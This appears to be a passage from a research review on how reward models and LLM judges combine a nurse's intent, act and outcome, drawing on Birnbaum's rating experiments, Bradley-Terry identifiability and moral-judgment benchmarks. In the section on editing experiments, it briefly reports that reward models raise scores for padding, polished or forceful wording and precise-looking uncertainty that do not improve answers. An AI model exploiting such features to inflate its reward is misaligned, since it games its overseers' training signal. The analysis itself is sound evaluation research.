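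The fourth experiment did not depend on a linear scale. Birnbaum asked 195 students to rate the difference in liking between two people, each described by two traits. A rating of 5 meant they liked both equally, and 9 meant they greatly preferred the second person.

| First person | Second person | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and obnoxious | Loyal and obnoxious | 6.37 |
| Malicious and understanding | Loyal and understanding | 7.58 |

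If people added the traits together, replacing "malicious" with "loyal" would make the same difference in both rows. This test assumes only that people give a larger felt difference a higher rating, and no rescaling that preserves order can make 6.37 equal to 7.58. Across such comparisons, the ratings of 170 students mostly agreed with the interaction, and those of 12 mostly contradicted it. Rescaling the first experiment to make its lines parallel would have removed a real effect.

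This is strong evidence that people don't form impressions of personality by adding traits or by averaging them with fixed weights. It doesn't rule out averaging that gives bad traits more weight, which Anderson had begun to use. Birnbaum objected that this version can fit so many patterns that it is hard to disprove.

The experiments also bear on how far we can trust parallel lines. Among neutral and pleasant traits, the ratings in 1974 looked nearly parallel, but in two of the three sets the values that Birnbaum derived from the difference judgments still fanned out. The uneven scale had apparently hidden part of the interaction. Anderson did not think such cancellation was a serious possibility. In 1982 Birnbaum suggested that fixed-weight averaging seemed to work mainly in small designs covering a narrow range of values, and the stamp stories are such a design.

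Similar evidence exists about wrongdoing, though the tests were weaker. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), 100 students judged pairs of bad acts, such as poisoning a neighbor's dog and bawling out servants in public. The worse act dominated, so the other made less difference. An averaging model's predictions still correlated at 0.94 with the ratings. To test whether the bottom of the scale caused this interaction, Birnbaum removed the pairs that contained either of the two worst acts. The interaction remained, as it did when 38 other students used a scale with more room for serious wrongs. The researchers who studied the lying husband and Alexandra could have used the same checks.

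Birnbaum's difference test would not work on an ordinary reward model. Researchers find the difference between two of its scores by subtracting one from the other, so the differences always agree with the scores and provide no independent check. Researchers would need people's choices for such a check.

### What Bradley-Terry training fixes

Suppose a share p of labelers prefers response A to response B, and the reward model predicts a share q. Its average loss on that pair is

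−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough network, training should therefore lead to

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

This fixes the unit of the reward scale, whereas nothing similar fixes the unit of a nine-point rating scale. Doubling every gap between scores would turn a prediction of 82% into one of 95%, and the loss would rise if 82% was right.

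The labelers' choices must also fit on a single scale. If 82% prefer A to B and 82% prefer B to C, the two score gaps of 1.5 add up to 3, so 95% should prefer A to C. If only 85% do, no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. Researchers could test for such failures by collecting choices between nurse cases, a check much like Birnbaum's third experiment.

Even when the scores fit, the gap between them measures how much people agree on which response is better, not how much better it is. If 99% of people prefer a nurse who greets the patient to one who is identical but stays silent, the gap is 4.6. If two-thirds think that injuring a patient is worse than falsifying a record, the gap is 0.7. The gap for the greeting is more than six times as large, even though the greeting is trivial and the other comparison involves serious wrongs.

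The table of doubling numbers raises the same issue. Birnbaum got additive values by assuming that judgments of every case vary by the same amount on people's inner scale. If the variation grew in proportion to the value, the same data would support multiplication. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes equal variation, so finding that a reward model adds would mean that it adds in log-odds. This would leave open whether labelers add on their own inner scale.

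### The part of the score that training ignores

Labelers compare responses to the same prompt. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x, and let g(x) be any function of the prompt alone. Adding it to every score gives a new reward model:

r′(x, A) = r(x, A) + g(x)

The loss depends only on the gap between two responses to one prompt, and

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + g(x) − r(x, B) − g(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

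The predictions are the same, so the loss is too. However many comparisons the labelers make, they provide no information about g.

For the nurse, this matters as soon as the prompt states the intent. Suppose the prompt is "A nurse who followed the protocol wanted to harm a patient. What happened?", with a matching version for the nurse who wanted to help, and the response gives the outcome. Two reward models might give these scores:

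| Intent stated in the prompt | Patient recovers | No change | Patient is injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help, both models | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| To harm, first model | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| To harm, second model | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Malice lowers every score by six points in the first model and raises every score by four in the second. Yet both models predict that 98% of people will prefer the recovery to the injury, whatever the nurse intended, and both have the same loss. The average effect of intent in each model therefore doesn't come from the labelers' preferences.

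The interaction between intent and outcome can still be measured. For each intent, researchers can take the difference between the recovery and injury scores, which cancels g, and then compare these differences. But if the prompt states both the intent and the act, g can depend on both, so the interaction between them is also undetermined. If the prompt contains the whole case, g can take a different value in each of the 27 cells. The raw scores of a fixed response such as "The nurse acted acceptably" could then form any pattern.

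The solution is to score two opposite verdicts on each case and subtract:

v(x) = r(x, "The nurse acted acceptably") − r(x, "The nurse acted wrongly")

Here g(x) cancels, and v(x) is the predicted log-odds that people prefer the favorable verdict on that case. Researchers can plot v for all 27 cases and look for parallel lines. If the reward model gives one verdict's wording a higher score by the same amount in every case, all the values of v shift equally and the lines stay parallel. A wording effect that varies by case, such as a higher score for stern language whenever someone is hurt, would shift the values unequally and could change whether the lines are parallel.

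A real network still gives g some value, which probably depends on the underlying language model, the starting values of the final layer and the details of training. A reward model that has learned to give lower scores to cruel responses may also give lower scores to prompts about cruel people, because the same parts of the network process both. That would be a real property of the network, but another network trained on the same comparisons might not share it. The InstructGPT adjustment, which set the average score of its labelers' responses to zero, doesn't help, because subtracting one constant from every score doesn't change the differences between prompts. Developers could determine g by having labelers compare responses to different prompts or rate single responses on an absolute scale.

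### Are the scores calibrated?

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match people's choices. For instance, when two responses' scores differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Training encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, especially for cases that differ from the training data, as most of the nurse cases do.

The 73% agreement rate among the InstructGPT labelers gives a rough idea of how large reward gaps should be. If every pair were equally difficult, that rate would mean that about 84% of labelers favored the more popular response, which corresponds to a gap of 1.65. A reward model that usually gave gaps of 6 on such pairs would predict near-unanimity, which is much more agreement than the labelers showed.

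Overconfidence doesn't affect the parallelism test if it multiplies every gap by the same number, because equal gaps stay equal. Uneven errors can create a false interaction. Suppose people's choices imply values of 0, 2, 2 and 4 for the four combinations of good and bad intent and outcome, but the reward model compresses high scores and gives 0, 2, 2 and 3. The scores now show an interaction that people's choices don't. Comparing the model's predictions with those choices would reveal the error, because the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the best case to either of the middle ones, but 88% do.

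An overall calibration check could miss this, because errors in one kind of text can offset errors in another. If the pairs were in random order, a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass, since it would always predict a 50% chance that the first response is preferred, and the first response would be preferred about half the time. It would be more useful to check calibration on the nurse cases themselves, at several sizes of score gap.

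Some training methods do not aim at calibration. One example is a margin loss, max(0, m − gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is zero once the gap reaches m. With m = 1, scores of 0, 2, 3 and 5 and scores of 0, 2, 3 and 9 both have zero loss if the labelers' preferences follow that order. The first set is additive and the second has an interaction contrast of 4, so the labelers' preferences can't explain why a network learned one set rather than the other.

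Bradley-Terry training can approach the same situation when the labels never conflict. If everyone always prefers A, the loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, and the actual gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. This is more likely when the labels come from a language model that gives the same answer every time. For reward models trained either way, crossovers and double cancellation are safer evidence than parallel lines.

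One of Anderson's objections to order tests is that a person may rank two similar cases differently on different days. Reward models avoid this problem because they normally give the same text the same score. Small changes in wording can still reverse the order, so researchers would need to test several versions of each case.

### Which uses depend on the size of the gaps?

| Use of the scores | What affects the result |
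|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on a benchmark of pairs | Order within each prompt |
| Best-of-N sampling | Order within each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift | Size of the gaps within each prompt |
| Keeping only text that scores above a cutoff | The whole score, including g |

Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 3 and 9, and another gives the natural logarithms of those scores, 1.10 and 2.20. Best-of-N sampling picks the same response with either model. In the formula that Christian and colleagues give for reinforcement learning, with β set to 1, the first model multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by about 403, and the second multiplies them by 3. A rescaling that doesn't affect a test based only on the order of scores can therefore change what the language model writes.

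The prompt term has no effect in that formula. It multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The two reward models that scored malice differently would therefore, in theory, train identical language models. But if a developer used them as filters and kept only stories scoring above 5, the first would remove every story about the malicious nurse and the second would keep them all.

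## What have tests of reward models found so far?

No known study has varied intent, act type and outcome independently in a reward model. Researchers have run similar experiments on prompted language models, as in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024). *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers 22 such models. Neither paper measures reward scores. The nearest evidence on reward models comes from benchmarks of moral stories, comparisons of reward models built on different language models, and experiments that edit one feature of a response and score it again. Together, these sources identify many features that change a reward score but show almost nothing about how those features combine.

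### Moral Stories changes the act and the outcome together

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models on 1,000 pairs of endings from Moral Stories. In one story, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, but his partner's is in the bathroom. The prompt gives this situation and his intention to brush his teeth. In one response, he buys a new toothbrush, brushes his teeth at work, and a coworker compliments his teeth. In the other, he uses his partner's toothbrush, and she finds out, ends the relationship and kicks him out. A model gets the pair right if it scores the first response higher. The prompt leaves out the norm about using only your own toothbrush, so the model has to supply it.

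The five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely got between 88% and 95% of the pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. These models clearly give higher scores to endings in which people follow norms and things go well. But Jerry's act and its result change together, so models that follow very different rules would pass the test. The scores below are invented.

| Rule | Buys, good result | Buys, bad result | Borrows, good result | Borrows, bad result |
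|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the act counts | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the outcome counts | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Act and outcome add | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both must be good | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark contains only cases from the first and last columns of the table, where all four rules agree, so even 100% accuracy would not show which rule a reward model follows.

Swapping the consequences would supply some of the missing cases. Jerry could use his partner's toothbrush, get to work on time and receive the compliment. The opposite swap wouldn't work, because his partner can't discover that he used her toothbrush if he bought a new one. Researchers would have to write a new bad outcome for the good act, such as Jerry missing a meeting because he stopped at the shop.

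The effect of intention is even harder to measure. Both endings share the same intention, so comparing their scores cancels its average effect. Intention could still change how much the act or the outcome counts. One of the five models, ArmoRM-8B, predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. This allows a configural rule, because a different intention in the prompt could change the weights. Moral Stories can't show whether this happens, since each story has only one intention.

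### ETHICS results depend on the prompt

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also used ETHICS, a benchmark with sections for different moral theories. These sections might seem to separate the features better, since one covers duties and another covers how pleasant a situation is. The table gives the range of accuracy for the same five reward models.

| Section | What the two responses contain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
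| Deontology | A reasonable and an unreasonable excuse | 86–94% |
| Justice | A reasonable and an unreasonable statement | 84–91% |
| Virtue | A trait that fits a person's behavior and one that doesn't | 93–98% |
| Commonsense | An acceptable and an unacceptable action | 48–72% |
| Utilitarianism | A more pleasant and a less pleasant situation | 42–56% |

Reward models' low accuracy on the utilitarianism section came largely from the test format, so it doesn't show that they have learned about duties and character but not about outcomes. The prompt asked whether "the following situation" was pleasant, and the response was the situation itself, which doesn't answer the question. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard test questions rose from 42–59% to 69–79%.

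A second problem with the commonsense section was that about half of its pairs joined unrelated texts. With properly matched pairs, the models' accuracy on the standard questions ranged from 39% to 89% under the original prompt and from 96% to nearly 100% when the prompt asked for an acceptable action. The model that scored 39% under the original prompt scored 99.6% under the new one.

The nurse cases carry the same risk. If the prompt asks whether a nurse acted well and the response only describes what the nurse did, the score may partly reflect how poorly the response answers the question. Comparing two opposite verdicts on each case, as suggested in the previous section, would avoid this mismatch.

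Training reward models on ethics has not filled the gap. *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) trained a small reward model for each of the five theories, but these models score written justifications for a verdict. In the test pairs, Google's Gemini always wrote the better justification and Meta's Llama 2 the worse one, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing Gemini's style. Reinforcement learning with these reward models also undid earlier progress. On the virtue section, ordinary training on examples had raised a language model's accuracy from 55% to 79%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 56%.

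### Does a better benchmark score mean better moral judgment?

Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a rank correlation of 0.80 between RewardBench accuracy and average accuracy on Moral Stories, ETHICS and a set of safety questions. However, 11 of the 24 were language models trained directly on preferences, whose scores were calculated from the probabilities they give to text. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.48, which could be due to chance in so small a group. For the same 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and on Moral Stories alone was 0.28.

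Two Skywork reward models rank in opposite order on RewardBench and Moral Stories. The 27-billion-parameter model had slightly higher accuracy on RewardBench, at 94.0% against 92.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On Moral Stories, the larger model got 65% of pairs right and the smaller one got 91%.

Models with higher benchmark accuracy more often favored sentences that went against racial and religious stereotypes, but this was not true of gender stereotypes. An overall bias figure can hide such differences between types of stereotype. For the smaller Skywork model, the log-odds of favoring the sentence that went against a stereotype were −0.04 overall, which looks neutral, but −0.56 for gender, −0.32 for occupation, 0.29 for race and 0.42 for religion. Averages over the nurse cases could also hide opposite effects.

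### What a reward model inherits

A reward model probably inherits part of any rule for cases like the nurse's from the language model it is built on. The best evidence that reward models inherit anything this way comes from Christian and colleagues. They compared the scores that ten reward models gave to one-word answers across 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Besides the differences over love and freedom, they found that models built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

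Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference. The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same direction before they were made into reward models. This showed in the probabilities they gave to words about achievement and relationships, and it was also true of earlier versions without instruction training. The researchers also calculated what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairings they tried, from small to large models, that reward was higher for "freedom" than for "love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

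Preference training reduced the inherited difference but did not always remove it. In reward models trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early, then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. About 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to offset it. Reward models built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

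In Anderson's terms, these results concern valuation, not integration. Two reward models could both add intent to outcome but value an injury differently, or they could agree on every value but combine the values by different rules. Scores for single words can't distinguish these possibilities. It is reasonable to guess that a combination rule is inherited too, but nobody has shown this.

Preference data can also greatly change a feature's effect when they address that feature directly. Revel and colleagues compared an open reward model with an earlier version that had not been trained on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. With other features equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the earlier version and 2.09 points higher in the later one. So inheritance should matter most in cases the comparisons seldom cover, such as the nurse's.

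### Editing one feature at a time

Editing the text and scoring it again is a more direct way to find out what changes the score. This method needs only the scores, whereas sparse autoencoders are used to find features inside the network.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The explainer reads both responses and proposes a behavior that might account for the difference, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. A second language model then adds this behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the addition should raise the score and the removal should lower it. The researchers then trained the explainer further on explanations that passed both tests.

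They then tried it on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each. These are the success rates for one of the three reward models they studied:

| Source of the explanation | Addition raises the score | Removal lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer (4-billion-parameter version) | 65% | 59% | 48% |

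The behaviors that passed were often matters of style. For another of the reward models, He and colleagues identified six behaviors that could raise a score without improving the answer, including padding, polished language, more forceful wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. Anyone writing nurse cases would have to keep all of these constant. If the sentence about malice were longer or more forceful than the sentence about kindness, both the style and the motive would affect the score.

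Language models rarely edit one feature of a response without changing others. Reber and colleagues, in earlier work described by He and colleagues, correct for this by rewriting a response twice and comparing the two rewrites. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead used fixed rules to neutralize formatting, wordiness and tone in the response that people had preferred. They recorded how much each edit changed the gap in score between that response and the rejected one, and whether it reversed their order. They then gave less weight in training to comparisons where these edits changed the gap a lot. On the hardest part of a benchmark, this raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41% to 50%.

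When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, the finished model was less accurate overall than one trained in the ordinary way (66% against 69%). A reward model's reliance on a feature evidently changes as it learns, so a combination rule found in a half-trained model might not hold once training is complete.

### Disagreement with human labels

Revel and colleagues looked at where a reward model's scores contradict people's choices. In 26% of the 160,800 pairs, their model gave the higher score to the response people had rejected, even after training on these comparisons. It ordered 18% of the pairs wrongly both before and after training, and another 8% correctly before training but wrongly after.

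Such disagreement could arise if people reject any harmful response, however helpful, while the reward model only subtracts points for harm. But the figure is weak evidence of that, because the labels are uncertain. The InstructGPT labelers, who worked on different data, agreed with one another about as often as this reward model agreed with people, so it may be doing about as well as another person would. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label every response as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, these labels did not favor either response. When they did favor one, they matched the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had always ordered correctly, but in only 34% of those it had always ordered wrongly. Either the two models make the same mistakes on the wrongly ordered pairs, or many of the human labels for those pairs are doubtful.

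Revel and colleagues asked which features predict disagreement, but their equation also adds the features together, so it can't reveal the pattern a veto would leave. In their test of rewritten text, changing the tone of about 1% of the pairs lowered agreement with people from 74% to 71%, and a preferred response that became less positive had 13% higher odds of losing its lead. Both figures are averages over whatever else the responses contained, so they can't reveal that pattern either.

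### What the fourth cell adds

Suppose a researcher starts with a nurse who means to help and whose patient recovers, then changes one feature at a time. Three invented reward models give these scores:

| Reward model | Means to help, patient recovers | Means to help, patient is injured | Means harm, patient recovers | Means harm, patient is injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
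| Malice makes the outcome irrelevant | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Malice makes the injury count more | 6 | 2 | 0 | −10 |

The two edits produce the second and third columns, which show that an injury lowers the score by four points and malice lowers it by six in all three models. Only the last column, where both features change, differs between the models. The interaction contrast is 0 for the first model, 4 for the second and −6 for the third.

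Repeating single edits on thousands of texts doesn't solve the problem if the researcher only averages the results. In the second model, malice lowers the score by six points when the patient recovers and by two when the patient is injured. The average reduction is therefore 5.6 points in a collection where nine patients in ten recover, and 2.4 points where only one in ten does. The reward model is the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of cases. The 2.09 points that Revel and colleagues report for harmlessness is an average of this kind and might be quite different in another set of conversations.

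What matters is keeping track of the other features when making the edit. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this in theory. They trained reward models on pairs of answers in which a language model had improved or worsened one quality, such as factual accuracy. Their mathematical analysis allows the true reward to include products of two qualities. If a and b are each 1 when a quality is present and 0 when it is absent, a simple case is

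reward = pa + qb + sab

Adding quality a raises the reward by p when b is absent and by p + s when b is present. The difference, s, is the interaction. Srivastava and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions including perfect edits, one can approximately recover all the coefficients from enough pairs of this kind. Their experiments measured how accurately the finished reward models ranked responses, which gives no estimate of s. With one base model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79% to 85%.

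The tests that He and colleagues ran come close to a two-by-two design. Testing each explanation gives four scores: the weaker response with and without the behavior, and the stronger response with and without it. Suppose adding a friendly opening raises the weaker response from 1.0 to 1.4, while removing one lowers the stronger response from 3.0 to 2.0. The explanation passes both tests, yet the opening is worth 0.4 points in one response and 1.0 in the other. He and colleagues counted only whether each score moved in the right direction, but comparing the sizes of the changes would show whether the behavior's effect depends on the rest of the response.

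In the last row of the table above, 17% of explanations worked only when the behavior was added and 10% only when it was removed. If the reward model simply added up features and every edit were clean, a behavior that helped one response would help the other too. These mixed results may reflect interactions between features, but clumsy editing could also produce them, so the combined 27% can't be used to estimate how common interactions are.

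Adding the fourth cell also makes the measurement less precise. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same texts and changed only the batch size, the number of texts the computer processes at once. This reversed between 0.2% and 4.3% of comparisons on the stereotype test, and between 2% and 20% on a test whose sentences differed mainly in a pronoun. If four scores have independent errors of equal size, a contrast calculated from them is twice as noisy as a single score, so a small interaction could be just numerical noise.

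### Do any features interact?

The most direct evidence of interaction concerns the style and safety of responses. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra features of each response: its length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity, and its similarity to the prompt. The scoring formula has a term for each feature and further terms that let a feature's effect depend on the text. The best model reached 0.84 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while models using the text alone stayed below 0.74. They report that the features had weak effects on their own but that their interactions influenced what the models learned.

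Refusals illustrate how this could happen. If refusing gains two points when a request is dangerous and loses two when it is harmless, the average effect in an evenly mixed set is zero, even though refusal matters in every case. An additive analysis would make refusal look unimportant. However, Oprea and Bâra built interaction terms into their reward models, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary reward model learns such interactions without them. Their result also concerns properties of an answer, such as length and toxicity, and a reward model may combine these differently from a nurse's motive and a patient's injury.

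There is good evidence that reward scores respond to harmlessness, tone and padding. There is also good evidence that stories in which people follow norms and things go well score higher than stories in which people break norms and things go badly, but it is unknown how much of this difference is due to the act and how much to the outcome. Intent is the least studied of the three features. Moral Stories holds it constant within each pair, and none of the editing experiments changed it. Nobody has yet reported a two-by-two table of reward scores for intent and outcome, which would need only four short texts per case.

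## How do language models use intent, act and outcome when asked to judge?

Researchers can give language models the same moral stories and rating scales that they give to people. These experiments are relevant to reward models because developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that some of the original model's preferences remain in the reward model. LLM judges also supply some of the labels that reward models learn from. If a judge treats malice as a veto when it labels pairs of responses, a reward model trained on those labels may learn to do the same.

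The experiments suggest which rules to look for in a reward model, but they can't show which one it follows. They collect verdicts, whereas a reward model gives a number to a finished response, and its training on preferences may have changed any rule it started with. A language model's rule may also change with the question, just as people give outcome more weight when they judge punishment than when they judge wrongness.

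### Early tests on moral stories

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers to people and to language models, the newest of which were GPT-4 and Claude v1. In one story, a teenager is about to set off explosives by accident, and the only way to stop him is to drop a cinderblock on his head. Two experts labeled the stories on five features, three of which roughly match intent (whether the harm is a means or a side effect), act (whether the agent uses personal force) and outcome (whether the harm was inevitable).

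People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to accept harm caused by personal force. Those two and Claude v1 were much more willing than the other models to accept inevitable harm. These results are average effects of single features. The stories were also poorly suited to finding interactions between features, because five two-level features have 32 combinations, with fewer than two stories per combination on average.

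*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. These models are now several generations old, but the results show how intent, act and outcome can be hard to separate in a model's judgments.

One experiment used Knobe's story about the indifferent chairman, changing the side effect from harming the environment to helping it but keeping his attitude the same. Among people, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% said he helped it intentionally. Answers from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro were always "intentionally" for the harm and never for the help. The outcome changed the models' judgments of intent, so a rule that adds a fixed value for each feature could fail before the features are combined. Stating the intent outright, as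 the nurse cases do, makes this effect less likely.

Two other experiments changed only whether a risky act ended badly. Respondents estimated how likely the bad outcome had been and rated recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. When each respondent saw only one outcome, a bad result raised all the ratings by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, with differences of 1.4 to 6.0 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.83 for people. These figures exaggerate the contrast because the models' answers varied about half as much as people's, and halving the spread doubles the effect size for the same difference in averages.

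When GPT-4 saw both outcomes together, its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed reliably between the two, but its ratings of blame and punishment still did. This could matter for training because an ordinary reward model reads one response at a time, while an LLM judge that compares two responses sees both. The judge might therefore give outcome a different weight than the reward model does, even if both came from the same language model.

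Two of the eight experiments tested interactions directly. The first varied whether someone broke the wording of a rule, whether they defeated its purpose, and whether that purpose was good or bad. Defeating the purpose raised people's ratings of rule violation by 2.02 points when the purpose was good, but by only 0.35 when it was bad. All four models showed this interaction. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, but they also showed a three-way interaction that people's ratings did not. The "purpose" here is the rule's, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the models treat an agent's intent.

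The second varied both the type of act and the causal structure. In one story, Billy enters a room where he is either allowed or forbidden to be, Suzy enters too, and a motion detector goes off. If the detector needs two people to set it off, people consider Billy more of a cause when he was forbidden to enter. If one person is enough, the effect reverses, and they consider him less of a cause when he was forbidden. This reversal is called a crossover. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated Billy as more of a cause when he broke the rule in both situations. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned the same way as people, but their results for the one-person detector were too uncertain to confirm a crossover.

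### Reasons to break a rule

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on dilemmas where one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader. The researchers kept the two options the same and changed one detail at a time, either stating the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the person choosing.

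Most of these changes made the models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Stating the benefit had the largest average effect on the models. Among 132 people surveyed about 20 of the dilemmas, stating the benefit had the smallest effect, at 8.3 points, and replacing strangers with family or friends had the largest, at 12.2.

Stating the benefit is the closest of the changes to a change in outcome, but a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life" also gives the agent a motive. The experiment therefore can't separate the models' response to outcome from their response to intent. It also can't show whether the changes interact, because no dilemma contained two of them.

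Models that usually followed the rules shifted by about as much as models that often broke them. This is consistent with the new detail adding a fixed amount, but doesn't establish it, because the comparison is between the averages of different models. A model that shifts by 20 points in half the dilemmas and doesn't shift in the other half has the same average as one that shifts by 10 points in all of them. An adding rule on that scale predicts only the second pattern.

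### Responsible but not penalized

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 language models on a scenario in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. It tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

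The models and people gave almost the same ratings of the patient's responsibility for the habit, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, but they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose the patient without the habit, while models using extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%. Most models nearly always chose to decide at random. The models also rated a decision based on the habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

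One part of the experiment varied the act by changing the patient's habit and whether the patient had stopped it after the diagnosis. Stopping hardly changed how responsible people thought the patient was for the habit, but it reduced how responsible they thought the patient was for the disease, and it had an even larger effect for missing out on the kidney. The models' judgments mostly followed the same pattern.

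Another part varied whether the patient knew about the risk, which is part of the patient's mental state but is not intent. People's answers barely changed, but the models assigned much less responsibility when the patient had no access to the information, and similarly when the patient had received false advice. Among models without extended reasoning, the share of answers giving the kidney to the other patient fell from 37.4% when the patient knew the risk to 12.6% when the information was unavailable.

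The study kept the medical need the same for both patients and varied stopping and knowledge in separate parts, so it can't show how act or mental state interacts with outcome. It does show that a strong judgment of responsibility can have almost no weight in the decision it seems to support. A reward model might likewise score "The nurse was responsible" and "The nurse should be punished" by different rules, so a result for one pair of opposite verdicts may not hold for another.

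### Combining other kinds of evidence

Some researchers have fitted explicit combination rules to language models, though not in moral cases. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line from a text description, an image, or both. They then tried to predict each model's estimate when it saw both from its estimates when it saw only the text or only the image. This resembles Anderson's method of leaving a feature out.

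They compared a simple average, a weighted average with fitted weights, and a weighted average in which the more consistent source counts for more. In the last of these, the weight of the text is

w = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

where σ² is the variance of the model's estimates from that source alone. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for text and 0.10 for images, text gets 80% of the weight. All three formulas are averaging rules, so comparing them shows how much each source counts but does not test averaging against multiplying. Accuracy on one source also did not guarantee good use of both: GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect with text but combined it inefficiently with images.

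Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, proposed an adding rule for what happens when a model that already leans toward one answer receives outside evidence for another. In simplified form, it is

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + evidence

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have a w of 1. In arithmetic problems, the nine models tested had w values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted their initial views.

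Suppose a model gives a wrong answer one-quarter the probability of the right one, and a calculator then reports the wrong answer. The wrong answer's initial log-odds against the right one are −1.39. If w, the weight on the initial log-odds, is 0.4 and the report adds 2, the final log-odds are 1.45, and the model picks the wrong answer over the right one 81% of the time. With a w of 1, it would do so 65% of the time.

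The rule also predicts that later evidence counts for more. If two reports each add 2, the model multiplies the first by 0.4 when the second arrives, so together they contribute 0.4 × 2 + 2 = 2.8 instead of 4. If intent and outcome worked like this, a reader who learned the outcome last would give it more weight, and swapping the sentences would change the judgment. This is a hypothesis, because Kawada and Kellis did not test moral cases.

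In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran a full factorial test of how models judge conflicting reports. The eight versions of each scenario varied whether the sources had a good record, whether the evidence clearly identified its subject, and whether the reports came from separate observations or the same one. The table shows results from 300 scenarios, in percentage points, based on how often a model chose one particular answer of the two available.

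| Model | Effect of a good record | Effect of separate observations | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.7 | 55.0 | −37.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 | 70.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

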